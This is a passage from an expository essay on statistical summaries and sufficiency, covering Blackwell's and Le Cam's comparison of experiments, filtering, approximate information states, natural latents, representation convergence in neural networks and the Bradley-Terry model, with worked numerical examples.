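A summary for a single purpose can be much shorter than a sufficient statistic, which has to serve everyone who might use the data. Suppose a laboratory measures each sample twice, getting xᵢ and yᵢ. If it wants to know only how precise its instrument is, it can keep the total Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² and the number of samples. A customer who wants the true value of one sample needs that sample's two measurements.

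### Blackwell's theorem

Statisticians call any source of information about an unknown θ an experiment. It consists of a set of possible signals and a probability for each signal at each value of θ. The full data are one experiment, and a summary of them is another. A decision problem consists of a set of possible actions and a loss for each action at each value of θ. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, someone using the first can achieve any expected losses that someone using the second can.

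Blackwell's theorem replaces this endless list of comparisons with one test. Experiment A is more informative than experiment B exactly when someone who sees only A's signal can simulate B. This means turning A's signal into an artificial signal that has the same distribution as B's at every θ, using a rule that may be random but cannot depend on θ. Blackwell first proved that being able to simulate B is always sufficient for A to be more informative, and that it is necessary when θ has only two possible values. He proved necessity in the general case in a second paper in 1953.

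One direction is easy. If A's user can simulate B, they can produce an artificial B signal and act on it as B's user would, so both have the same expected loss.

van Rooyen (2025) proves the other direction in *On Experiments* using a game. One player chooses a decision rule for A's user, and an opponent chooses the losses, trying to make A's user do worse than B's. If A is more informative, then for each choice of losses, some rule lets A's user do at least as well as B's. The minimax theorem then guarantees that a single rule does this for all losses. Let the possible actions be announcements of a B signal, and let B's user announce the signal that arrives. A rule that does at least as well under all losses must announce each signal with the same probabilities as B's user at every θ, so it simulates B using A.

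Anyone who has the data can compute a summary T, so the data are at least as informative as T. By the theorem, T is as informative as the data exactly when someone can use T alone to generate artificial data with the right distribution at every θ. This is the textbook definition of sufficiency, so the sufficient statistics are exactly the summaries that, for any decision problem, allow choices as good as those made with the full data.

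QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* includes a small example whose numbers could describe a swab test:

| | Positive | Unclear | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Healthy | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Suppose a clerk records only "positive" or "negative", and tosses a coin when the result is unclear. The record is then right for 75 per cent of infected patients and 75 per cent of healthy ones. If half of all patients are infected, a doctor who has to guess each patient's status will be wrong 25 per cent of the time with either the original result or the clerk's record, because an unclear result is no better than a coin toss.

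But suppose the doctor is deciding whether to give a treatment that benefits an infected patient by 1 and harms a healthy patient by 4. Treatment is worthwhile only if the probability of infection is above 80 per cent. An original positive result raises it to 86 per cent, but a positive in the clerk's record raises it to only 75 per cent. With the original results, the doctor treats 35 per cent of patients, for an average gain of 0.1 per patient. With the clerk's record, the doctor should treat nobody, so the average gain is zero.

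Two summaries of the same data can each be better for some decisions. For example, three tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability θ can be summarised by the first toss or by the majority result. If a yes-or-no signal is yes with probability p, adding randomness to it can only change that probability to a + bp, where a and b are constants. The majority result is heads with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, which is not a linear function of θ, so neither summary can simulate the other. The majority is better for telling a coin with θ = 0.4 from one with θ = 0.6, since it is right 65 per cent of the time and the first toss 60 per cent. The first toss is better for telling a coin that never lands heads from one that does so a tenth of the time. Only the second coin can produce heads, and it does so on the first toss with probability 10 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent for the majority.

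The majority keeps more mutual information (defined in "Summaries that lose a little"), but mutual information is the value of a signal for one particular decision. In that decision, someone has to state a probability for every value of θ, and their loss is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true value. Van Rooyen shows that mutual information is the amount by which the signal reduces their expected loss.

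### What an imperfect summary can cost

In the 1960s Lucien Le Cam turned Blackwell's test into a measure of distance. Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models*, defines the deficiency of experiment A with respect to experiment B as

δ(A, B) = min over simulations, max over θ, of TV(simulated B, real B)

TV is the total variation distance, here the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The deficiency is zero when A's user can simulate B perfectly. If all losses lie between 0 and 1, then for every decision rule that uses B there is a rule that uses A with

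expected loss with A ≤ expected loss with B + δ(A, B), at every θ

A's user simulates B as well as possible and applies B's rule to the simulated signal. This changes the probability of any event by at most δ, so if losses lie between 0 and 1, the average loss changes by at most δ. Le Cam also proved the converse, that if A's user can come within ε of B's user in every such decision problem, the deficiency δ is at most ε. So δ is the smallest bound on the extra loss that one can guarantee without knowing the decision.

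Someone with the clerk's record can imitate the original swab results by relabelling 30 per cent of the entries "unclear", chosen at random. For infected patients this gives 52.5 per cent positive, 30 per cent unclear and 17.5 per cent negative, instead of 60, 30 and 10. The distance is 0.075, and no other rule makes it smaller. Using the clerk's record therefore adds at most 0.075 to the expected loss in any decision whose losses lie between 0 and 1. In the treatment decision, outcomes range from a gain of 1 to a loss of 4, so the limit is 5 times larger, or 0.375. The actual increase was 0.1.

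When n is large, using Hayashi and Tan's approximate summaries in place of the full data barely worsens the expected outcome of any decision with bounded stakes, because the summaries' total variation error tends to zero as n grows.

This guarantee weakens as the worst possible loss grows. If the worst mistake is a million times as bad as an ordinary one, a deficiency of one in a million still allows an expected loss as large as an ordinary mistake. A summary that is safe for everyday decisions may therefore be dangerous when a rare error would be catastrophic.

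### When the decision is known in advance

Suppose the temperature of a chemical tank differs from its target by x degrees, where x has a standard normal distribution. An operator has to turn the heating one step up or one step down, and a step in the wrong direction incurs a loss of 1. The operator needs only the sign of x, so one bit is enough, even though x itself has infinitely many digits.

An inspector of the same tank has to decide whether to shut it down. It needs to be shut down if it is more than 2 degrees off target in either direction. A missed shutdown carries a loss of 10 and a needless one a loss of 1. Deviations this large occur 4.6 per cent of the time and are equally likely to be positive or negative. After the inspector learns the sign, the probability of a large deviation is still 4.6 per cent, so the best choice is never to shut the tank down, with an average loss of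 0.46. Someone who knows nothing about x would make the same choice and have the same average loss. Knowing the size of the deviation without its sign would reduce the inspector's loss to zero, but the operator would have to guess the direction.

For other decisions the sign is partly useful. An engineer might set a dial to cancel the deviation, with a loss equal to the squared remaining error. The average loss is then 1 if the engineer has no information, 0.36 if the engineer knows only the sign, and zero if the engineer knows x itself.

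When there are only a few actions to choose from, the shortest summary is the name of the best action. Someone who has to walk either left or right along the wall to find the lamp needs one bit, however many flashes there have been. The KPD theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns summaries that give the right posterior, and choosing between left and right requires much less information than that. But someone has to process the flashes to find that bit, and if more flashes arrive, the bit isn't enough to revise the choice.

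The tank's operator would have the same difficulty with repeated noisy readings of a constant deviation. Whether the readings so far add up to 0.1 or to 50, the best guess is that the deviation is positive. A further reading of −1 would reverse that guess if the total were 0.1, but not if it were 50. The operator can therefore make today's decision from the sign of the total alone, but also needs its size to make tomorrow's.

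### Belief states and filters

A decision-maker in a changing world needs a summary it can keep up to date. One such summary is the belief state, the posterior distribution of the world's current state given all past observations and actions. Researchers have known since Karl Johan Åström's work in 1965 that a decision-maker who knows how the world behaves can keep only the belief state and discard everything else (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2020, *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*).

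For the clinic that tests a patient every day, the belief state is one number, the probability that the patient is infected. Suppose an infected patient stays infected until the next day with probability 0.9, and a healthy one becomes infected with probability 0.05. The test is positive for 80 per cent of infected patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones. If yesterday's probability was 0.2, today's before the test is

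0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

and after a positive result it is

(0.22 × 0.8) / (0.22 × 0.8 + 0.78 × 0.1) = 0.69

The clinic can then throw the old results away. With m possible hidden states instead of two, it would need m − 1 numbers. The summary works only if the clinic knows the rates of infection, recovery and error. If it has to learn them from the same results, its posterior must cover the rates as well as the patient's status, and in general that posterior has no exact summary of fixed size.

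A hidden state that varies continuously raises the same problem even when all the rates are known, because the belief state is then a whole function. The best-known exception is the Kalman filter, which applies when the state's changes and the observations are both linear with normal noise. The belief state then remains a normal distribution, so its mean and covariance are enough to describe it.

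Suppose a boat drifts along a canal. Its position changes each hour by a normally distributed amount with variance 1, and a satellite fix has an error with variance 2. If the variance of the current estimate is 1, an hour's drift raises it to 2. The old estimate and the new fix are now equally reliable, so the new estimate is halfway between them, and its variance is 1 again. An estimate of 10 and a fix of 14 give 12, and if the next fix is 9, the estimate becomes 10.5. The latest estimate is the only number that has to be kept from the entire history. The variance does not have to be stored, because it does not depend on the observations and can be calculated before any arrive, as Campillo and Corso (2026) point out in *A Guided Tour of the Equations of Nonlinear Filtering for Diffusion Processes*.

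Few other systems have an exact filter of fixed size, and the known examples depend on special structure (Campillo and Corso). The most notable is the Beneš filter, which applies to systems whose nonlinear dynamics keep the belief state within an exponential family.

In *Nonexistence of finite dimensional filters for conditional statistics*, Hazewinkel, Marcus and Sussmann study a simple-looking system in which a quantity x wanders at random and an instrument measures its cube with added noise. They prove that, unless a function of x is constant or grows extremely fast, no smooth filter with a fixed number of variables can compute its expected value given the measurements so far. This rules out such filters for the expected value of x itself and for the probability that x is positive. Asking for one quantity instead of the whole posterior therefore does not guarantee a short running summary.

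The proof uses two operations that change the belief state. The wandering of x spreads it out, and each measurement reweights it. Combining these operations in different orders generates every differential operator with polynomial coefficients. A smooth filter of fixed size would need operations on its own variables that combine in the same way. The only operations that do so leave every variable unchanged, so the filter could only produce a constant.

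A change in how x moves can restore a short summary. *A finite dimensional filter with exponential conditional density* (2009) keeps the cubic measurements but adds a force on x that depends on x, on the time t and on the running total Y of the measurements. The density of x given the measurements is then proportional to

exp(Y · x³ − (1 + t/2) · x⁶)

This is an exponential family, and a machine needs only the total Y and a clock. But the force must follow exactly the right formula, and few real systems would do so by chance.

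### Approximate information states

A decision-maker with a known goal may not need the whole belief state. Subramanian and colleagues define an information state as a function Z of the history that meets two conditions, whatever the history and the next action:

- Z and the action give the same expected reward as the full history and the action.
- Z and the action give the same distribution for the next value of Z as the full history and the action.

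The sign of the operator's total did not meet the second condition. Subramanian and colleagues prove that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) based on Z alone can be as good as any policy based on the full history.

One of their examples is a machine that wears out in stages, whose owner can find out its condition only by stopping it. The condition at the last inspection or repair and the time since then form an information state. The owner can keep track of these two facts without knowing how fast the machine wears. In another example, the world and the rewards are symmetric around zero, so the absolute value of the state is enough for making decisions.

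An approximate information state meets both conditions with small errors. Its prediction of the next reward is off by at most ε, and its prediction of its own next value is off by at most δ in some measure of distance between distributions. The loss then has a limit. With total variation as the distance, rewards between 0 and 1, and T steps, their bound works out as

lost value ≤ 2Tε + T(T − 1)δ

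The first term adds up the errors in the predicted rewards. The second grows faster because an error about the next state affects every later reward. The first term has a factor of 2 because the planner can overrate the plan it chooses and underrate the best one.

If ε and δ are both 0.01, the loss over 10 steps is at most 1.1 out of a possible 10. Over 100 steps the bound is 101, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 100. When rewards continue forever but are discounted by a factor γ at each step, the δ term grows like 1/(1 − γ)². An earlier bound for a related problem grew like 1/(1 − γ)³, which is about 100 times larger at γ = 0.99. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) extends the approach to decision-makers who plan for the worst outcome instead of the average one, and also bounds their loss.

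A machine can learn such a summary from data by adjusting it until its prediction errors are small. But the guarantee requires small errors for every possible history, and training normally reduces only the average error over the histories that occurred. Subramanian and colleagues also do not say when a short information state exists. Like generalized KPD, their theorems assume a good summary and derive its consequences.

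### When the goal is unknown

A known goal can make most of the world irrelevant. In another of Subramanian and colleagues' examples, the state has two components. The reward depends only on the first, which changes independently of the second. The first component is then an information state, so a machine can ignore the second.

A value learner starts without this knowledge. Suppose a machine controls a gate in a dam. Each evening it can record whether the reservoir is high and whether the river is warm. Each is true half the time, independently of the other. The next morning it opens the gate or leaves it shut. Its owners want either to prevent floods, so the gate should be open exactly when the reservoir is high, or to protect the fish, so it should be open exactly when the river is warm. The right setting earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The machine assigns a probability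 of 90 per cent to the goal of preventing floods.

If the owners state their goal before the evening, the machine can record the one relevant fact and always earn 1. Suppose instead that it records only the reservoir level, and the owners state their goal overnight. It still earns 1 if they want to prevent floods, but if they want to protect the fish, it has to guess and earns 1/2 on average. Its expected reward is 0.95, compared with 1 if it had recorded both facts.

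If the owners never state their goal, knowing the river's temperature doesn't help the machine. Whenever the two facts call for different settings, the machine should follow the reservoir level, because preventing floods is the more likely goal. Its expected reward is 0.95 with or without the temperature. Uncertainty about the goal therefore doesn't make the temperature useful unless the machine also expects to learn more about the goal after making its summary.

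The stakes matter as well as the probabilities. Suppose a wrong setting does 20 times as much harm if the owners want to protect the fish, and they will state their goal overnight. Recording only the reservoir level now leads to an average daily loss of 0.1 × 1/2 × 20 = 1, while recording only the temperature leads to a loss of 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45. A machine with room for one fact should therefore record the temperature, even though it matters only for the less likely goal.

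Discarding a feature can also stop the machine from learning what the goal is. If the owners set the gate by hand for a month to protect the fish, their settings will match the reservoir level on only about half the days. From a record of levels and settings, the machine could work out that they were not trying to prevent floods. But unless it had already considered the fish, it could not find out what they were doing instead. ("Learned summaries in reward models and their failure under optimisation" discusses features that trained reward models omit.)

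A summary made before the goal is known must predict the reward under every goal that is still possible. It can be short even if there are infinitely many such goals. For example, if every candidate reward is a weighted sum of the same ten features, with unknown weights, it is enough for the summary to predict those features and its own next value. But if the goal could be any function of the world's state, Blackwell's theorem implies that the summary must be sufficient for the state itself. In most worlds, no exact summary of that kind has a fixed size.

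## Summaries that people can understand

The theorems so far do not distinguish legible summaries from illegible ones. Any reversible relabelling of a sufficient statistic is also sufficient, so by this standard a scrambled code for a patient's temperature is as good as the temperature itself. A legible summary has to use concepts that people already have or could learn.

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reason why short summaries and human concepts might coincide. It combines three claims:

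- For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information about it that matters far away.
- Many kinds of mind, including AI systems, learn roughly the same summaries.
- The concepts that people use in everyday thought and language are among these summaries.

The first claim could be true without the other two. Chan and colleagues use the example of a turning gear. One machine might track its speed and temperature, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. Both machines would have small summaries, but they would not share them. AI systems could also converge with one another on concepts that no person understands. If all three claims are true, people could hope to find familiar concepts inside an AI system and check what it has learned about them.

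### The telephone theorem

*The Telephone Theorem* presents an early result of Wentworth's on the first claim. It starts from the fact that physical influences have to pass through whatever lies between their source and the things they affect. The heat of a toaster, for example, reaches a thermometer across the room through many layers of air. M₀ is the state of the toaster, and M₁, M₂, … are the states of successive layers, each of which depends on the toaster only through the layer before it.

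Information about the toaster can only decrease from one layer to the next. The loss at each step is

I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) = average of D(P(M₀ | Mₙ) ‖ P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁))

where I is mutual information and D is relative entropy, as in "Summaries that lose a little". If the information is finite at the start, the losses cannot add up to more than that amount, so they must shrink towards zero. Far from the toaster, neighbouring layers therefore give almost the same posterior for M₀. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint, meaning that some function of one layer equals some function of the next. Information that no such constraint carries eventually disappears.

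Suppose each player in the children's game that gives the theorem its name confuses "dish" and "fish" one time in ten but always passes on the right number of words. After 20 players, the number of words is still right, but the chance that the word is right is 50.6 per cent, barely better than a guess.

The layers can also be moments in time. In a closed box of gas, collisions quickly amplify any uncertainty about the individual molecules. Soon only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box help predict what the gas will do.

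The constraint has to be exact only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, each with an error of about 1 millimetre, and throws the first away. They then cut two copies of each copy, and so on for 20 rounds. Each of the million or so final strings is typically wrong by about 4.5 millimetres, but their average is wrong by only about 1 millimetre. Further rounds hardly change the average, so it still carries information about the original length, though no single string does so reliably.

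A commenter on the post called the mathematics close to tautological, since the posterior for M₀ is always a sufficient summary and a finite amount of information cannot keep shrinking by a fixed amount forever. That is a fair description of the proof, but the link to deterministic constraints is useful because looking for conserved quantities is much easier than calculating probabilities over long distances. The theorem does not limit the size of the summary (see "Worlds whose parts depend on one another"). The summary also depends on the chosen chain of layers, so the theorem does not show that observers in different places would need the same summary.

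### The maximum-entropy conjecture

Even when a high-level concept is simple, the low-level details may be hard to describe. Suppose a piece of wood is made of 100 small patches, each with ten possible states. A full table of their joint distribution, given everything we know about the wood as a whole, would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

Wentworth conjectured in 2022 that such distributions usually have a much simpler form:

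P(x | λ) = h(x) · exp(λ · Σgᵢ(xᵢ, parents of xᵢ)) / Z(λ)

Here x is the low-level state and λ is the high-level concept, perhaps after relabelling. This is an exponential family, and also the maximum-entropy distribution for given averages of the totals. In an ideal gas, gᵢ is the kinetic energy of one molecule and λ is −1/T, where T is the temperature in suitable units. If the conjecture were true, a machine could store the functions gᵢ and a few values of λ instead of an enormous table.

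*Maxent and Abstractions* gives two partial arguments, one of which extends the telephone theorem. As information passes from layer to layer, the distribution of the details mixes, which tends to raise its entropy. The conserved quantities keep their averages, so we might expect the distribution to spread out as far as those averages allow. Wentworth tested this on small systems by computer, but called the argument hand-wavy. The argument also doesn't explain why the conserved quantities would be sums of local terms, because a chain of layers has no other spatial structure.

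The other argument defines a concept by its redundancy. Suppose we pick one variable, replace it with a new value drawn from its distribution given all the others, and repeat this many times with different variables. Information that only one variable contains soon disappears, while information that many variables share survives. If we did this to small patches of a photograph of a red bicycle, the scratches would change but the frame would stay red.

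Wentworth hoped to apply generalized KPD by treating the final state of this process as the unknown and the original state as the data. That requires that the surviving information fit into a few numbers and that the original variables form a sparse network once the final state is known. The result would be the exponential form, apart from some exception variables.

The proof failed at the second requirement. Wentworth's proof that the original network keeps its structure turned out to be wrong. In 2023 Wentworth told Chan and colleagues that the whole maximum-entropy statement had an 80 per cent chance of being false. The first requirement was an assumption, as it is in generalized KPD.

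### What the theorems leave out

Chan and colleagues also raised four objections to the wider theory, and Wentworth accepted most of them.

Information theory measures how much information a summary contains, but not how hard it is to use. For example, a one-way permutation scrambles its input without losing any information, and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled output is a perfect summary by any measure of lost information, but nobody could read it. Two minds could therefore have the same information about the world and be unable to translate between their concepts. Wentworth agreed entirely, and said that this problem had become the main focus of the work.

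The results also depend on how we divide the world into variables. Suppose two particles are either both near +5 or both near −5 on a line, with small independent normal deviations. We can tell which side they are on from either position alone, so this information is redundant. But we can also describe the same system by the particles' centre of mass and the difference between their positions. The centre of mass is near +5 or −5, while the difference is always near zero and independent of the side, so no information is redundant in this description.

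Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, and that this strongly favours some ways of dividing up the world. For example, it makes little sense to mix the states of five distant places into one variable. Erik Jenner answered that physicists often describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it. This objection still seems to stand, because locality rules out many strange descriptions but no theorem identifies the right one among those that remain.

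Another difficulty is that the telephone theorem describes the limit of infinite distance. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out all trace of it before it reaches another galaxy. Taken literally, the theorem would count the speed as an irrelevant detail. Most useful concepts apply at some middle range of distances, and the theorem does not specify where that range begins or ends. Wentworth accepted this too, and later said that finite cases had been harder than expected.

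The last objection concerns the size of the summaries. Wentworth had once written that the existence of low-dimensional summaries was "now basically proven". Chan and colleagues pointed out that the theorems did not address the number of dimensions, and Wentworth conceded that the claim had been overexcited. Conserved quantities in physics are often few, which had made it seem that deterministic constraints would generally be few as well, but Wentworth now thinks this may not be true. The theorems also do not separate the surviving information into distinct concepts, such as a gear's speed and its temperature.

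### Natural latents

Wentworth's later work with David Lorell needs neither an infinite distance nor an exponential family. A latent is a hidden variable in someone's model of the world, such as the bias of a coin. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing which latent he uses.

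They assume that both latents satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent. Alice's latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine it. The temperature of a gas comes close to satisfying both conditions. We can measure it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, knowing the details of one portion barely helps us predict the details of another.

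If Alice's latent is natural, it must be a function of Bob's. By redundancy, Alice's latent equals some function f₁(X₁) and also some function f₂(X₂). By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once we fix the value of Bob's latent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Two quantities that are independent and always equal must be constant, so each value of Bob's latent allows only one value of Alice's.

Conversely, only natural latents are guaranteed to be a function of whatever latent Bob uses. Bob could use X₁ itself as a latent, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. He could equally well use X₂. To have the guarantee, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Bob's latent is natural as well, each is a function of the other.

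The guarantee weakens gradually when the conditions are only approximately true. Let ε₁ be the mutual information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Bob's latent, and let ε₂ be the most uncertainty that can remain about Alice's latent after seeing only one of the two parts. Measured in bits,

uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin whose bias has a uniform prior. Bob's latent is the bias, so ε₁ is zero. In place of Alice's latent, they take the majority result of the first batch. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about this result, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias can be uncertain about the majority result by at most 0.12 bits. The actual figure is about 0.04. (The majority result is not itself a natural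 latent, because the two batches still share information about the bias once we know it.)

Many pairs of variables have no exact natural latent. Suppose a patient takes two imperfect tests for an infection, and any combination of results is possible. The infection explains why the results tend to agree, but neither result determines whether the patient is infected. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when the two variables have some function in common and are otherwise independent.

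### Natural latents on a continuous scale

The position of the lamp from earlier sections is a continuous quantity. If we split a million flashes into two halves, each half locates the lamp to within about 2 millimetres, but neither determines its position exactly, so exact redundancy fails. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier definition, which they call stochastic, is more lenient. It requires only that either half add little information about the latent once we have the other half. For the lamp, the second half adds half a bit, because doubling the number of flashes halves the variance of the estimate.

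We could instead use a deterministic latent by rounding the lamp's position so that both halves nearly always give the same value. But if we round to the nearest metre, the halves still share about six bits of information about where the lamp is within that metre, so mediation fails. If we round to the nearest millimetre, the halves often disagree.

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever there is a good stochastic latent, there is also a deterministic one that is nearly as good. They announced a proof in 2025, but Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw after working through it for about 20 hours, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, written with help from language models and verified with the proof checker Lean. It shows that for any two observed variables with finitely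 many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. Other contributors then reduced the factor to 96, and one showed that it cannot be lower than 1.948.

Even a factor of 96 makes the bound too loose to be useful for the lamp. The lamp's exact position has a total stochastic error of one bit, half a bit for each half of the data, so the theorem guarantees only that the deterministic latent's error is at most 96 bits. But if the lamp can be anywhere along a two-kilometre stretch of wall, the two halves share only about 17 bits. A latent containing no information would have an error of about 17 bits, well within that limit. The theorem becomes useful when the stochastic error is much smaller than a hundredth of a bit.

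### How natural latents differ from short sufficient statistics

The lamp's position comes within one bit of being a natural latent in the stochastic sense, even though its flashes do not come from an exponential family and have no short exact summary. The conditions for a natural latent do not restrict the mathematical form of the details. The KPD theorem assumes a summary of limited size and derives the form of the distribution, whereas the natural latent theorem assumes mediation and redundancy and derives a relationship between two agents' concepts.

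Natural latents can also be any size. If X₁ and X₂ are identical copies of a photograph, the whole photograph is a natural latent. If natural latents exist and different minds use latents that satisfy mediation, the theory supports the claim that those minds share concepts, but it does not prove that the shared concepts are small. Wentworth and Lorell argue less formally that minds with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, because a natural latent contains no more information than any other latent that satisfies mediation.

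The new approach deals with some of the earlier objections, since its theorems apply to finite systems and include explicit limits on error. Wentworth wrote in *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) that approximation had been the biggest problem with the earlier mathematics and natural latents had basically solved it. But Alice and Bob must already agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, so the choice of variables still matters.

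The encoding problem also remains. If Bob's latent is a scrambled version of Alice's, the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but Alice may be unable to carry it out. Even without deliberate scrambling, one agent might store a gear's speed and temperature while another stores their sum and difference. Both pairs contain the same information, and the theorem does not identify which one people would recognise. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth lists finding natural representations among the main unsolved problems, along with finding the laws that relate high-level variables to one another.

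The essay *Condensation* introduces Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which also deals with when two agents must share latent variables but focuses more on how an agent organises information. It covers how to store information so that an agent can retrieve only the parts relevant to a given question, much as a library catalogue helps a reader find one book.

### Do trained networks share concepts?

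Experiments can test whether different minds converge. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. In one test they used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many items the two lists had in common. The overlap grew as the language models improved, reaching about 16 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance.

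Other measures of similarity can rise for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. Centred kernel alignment, for example, compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one network with those in another, and gives a score between 0 and 1. Suppose we replace both networks with tables of random numbers for 1,000 items. In the measure's standard form, the score is about 0.09 if each item has 100 numbers, 0.5 if it has 1,000, and 0.8 if it has 4,000. Larger networks can therefore look more alike even if they have nothing in common.

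Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by comparing the real score with scores for shuffled items, where any similarity is due to chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in global measures disappeared. There was still significant agreement between networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, on which items are close neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

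Two later papers complicate this result. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that vision and language models also agree about relationships that span the whole set of items, and that this agreement remains after the correction and generally grows with the models' capacity. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that such findings differ partly because the tests measure different kinds of agreement. For example, if one network places three items at 1, 2 and 4 on a line and another places them at 1, 2 and 40, each item has the same nearest neighbour in both, but the third item is much farther from the others in the second network.

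*Back into Plato's Cave* found that the overlap between networks' lists of neighbours falls sharply when the set of items is larger, and concluded that networks share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to the use of a fixed number of neighbours. Ten neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of a thousand photographs, but only the closest 0.001 per cent of a million, so the larger test measures agreement about much finer distinctions.

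These experiments support a limited form of convergence. They are weaker evidence about minds in general than they may seem, because most of the networks learned from photographs and text that people made. Those networks might agree because they learned from similar records of the human world, not because any mind would use the same concepts.

Networks can also learn different representations from the same data. Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda in which this happened on a mathematical task, even though the networks had the same architecture and saw the same examples in the same order. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes a more controlled test with small image-recognition networks. The images showed objects with one of two shapes and one of two colours, with 1,000 examples per class, and the size, orientation and background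 varied at random. The researchers measured how abstract each network's representation was, which roughly means how similarly a change of colour affects the network's activity for each shape. Across 20 random starts, representations were less abstract in networks with larger initial weights and more abstract in deeper networks. So how a network represents a concept depends on its design and starting point as well as on the world.

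Some direct evidence suggests that human concepts are among the shared ones. Children learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every possible way of grouping objects. Researchers have also found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. But a commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* objected that concepts like "love" or "humour" may depend much more on the kind of mind that uses them than a concept like "tree" does. This matters for value learning because so many of the things people value are like love and humour.

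Some accurate models of the world may also have no summary that people could follow. *The Plan − 2025 Update* discusses why so many technical subjects use diagrams of boxes connected by lines. One reader suggested that people draw such diagrams only where a few causes matter, because they cannot keep track of more. Methanol freezes at about −98 °C, and chemists can calculate this by simulating its molecules. But nobody draws a diagram to explain why it freezes at −98 rather than −96, because the diagram would need too many lines for anyone to understand.

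## Compressing records of human choices

A machine that learns what people want from their choices could compress the evidence (the record of who chose what) or the preferences behind the choices. It usually represents those preferences as a reward function, which gives every outcome a score. A summary of the evidence is a statistic, while the reward function is the unknown θ, or an estimate of it.

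A description of someone's preferences can be short even when a summary of the evidence from their choices is long, and vice versa. Suppose a woman's preferences about room temperature depend only on her ideal temperature, and she makes a series of noisy choices between pairs of temperatures. One number describes her preferences, but for most kinds of noise, an exact summary of the evidence about that number has to grow with the number of choices. Conversely, a record of someone's votes for two parties can be compressed to two counts, even if the reasons for those votes would take many pages to explain.

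### Counting wins

The simplest records consist of choices between two items. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item i a score λᵢ and assumes that the log-odds of choosing one item over another equal the difference of their scores:

P(i over j) = exp(λᵢ) / [exp(λᵢ) + exp(λⱼ)]

Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 in a study of chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. If the choices are independent given the scores, each choice of item i puts one factor of exp(λᵢ) in the numerator, whichever item it beat. The likelihood of the whole record is therefore

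exp(Σwᵢλᵢ) / Π[exp(λᵢ) + exp(λⱼ)]^mᵢⱼ

where wᵢ is the number of times item i won, mᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j, and the product runs over all pairs. This is an exponential family whose totals are the wins. The denominator does not depend on the results, so for someone who knows how often each pair came up, the wins are sufficient for the scores.

For example, suppose a café asks its customers to choose between two drinks at a time, with 20 comparisons for each pair. Here are two possible records:

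| Pair | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Tea v coffee | 15–5 | 20–0 |
| Coffee v juice | 15–5 | 20–0 |
| Tea v juice | 18–2 | 13–7 |

Tea has 33 wins, coffee 20 and juice 7 in both records, so the two records give the same evidence about the scores under the Bradley-Terry model. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains that the best-fitting scores make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Here the values of exp(λ) for tea, coffee and juice are in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1. Under these scores tea beats coffee 75 per cent of the time and juice 90 per cent of the time, which gives 15 + 18 = 33 expected wins.

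The first record fits these scores perfectly, but the second hardly fits them. If tea beats coffee 75 per cent of the time, the probability of a 20–0 result is only 0.3 per cent. Someone who kept only the win totals could not tell which record they came from, and so could not find out that the model was wrong.

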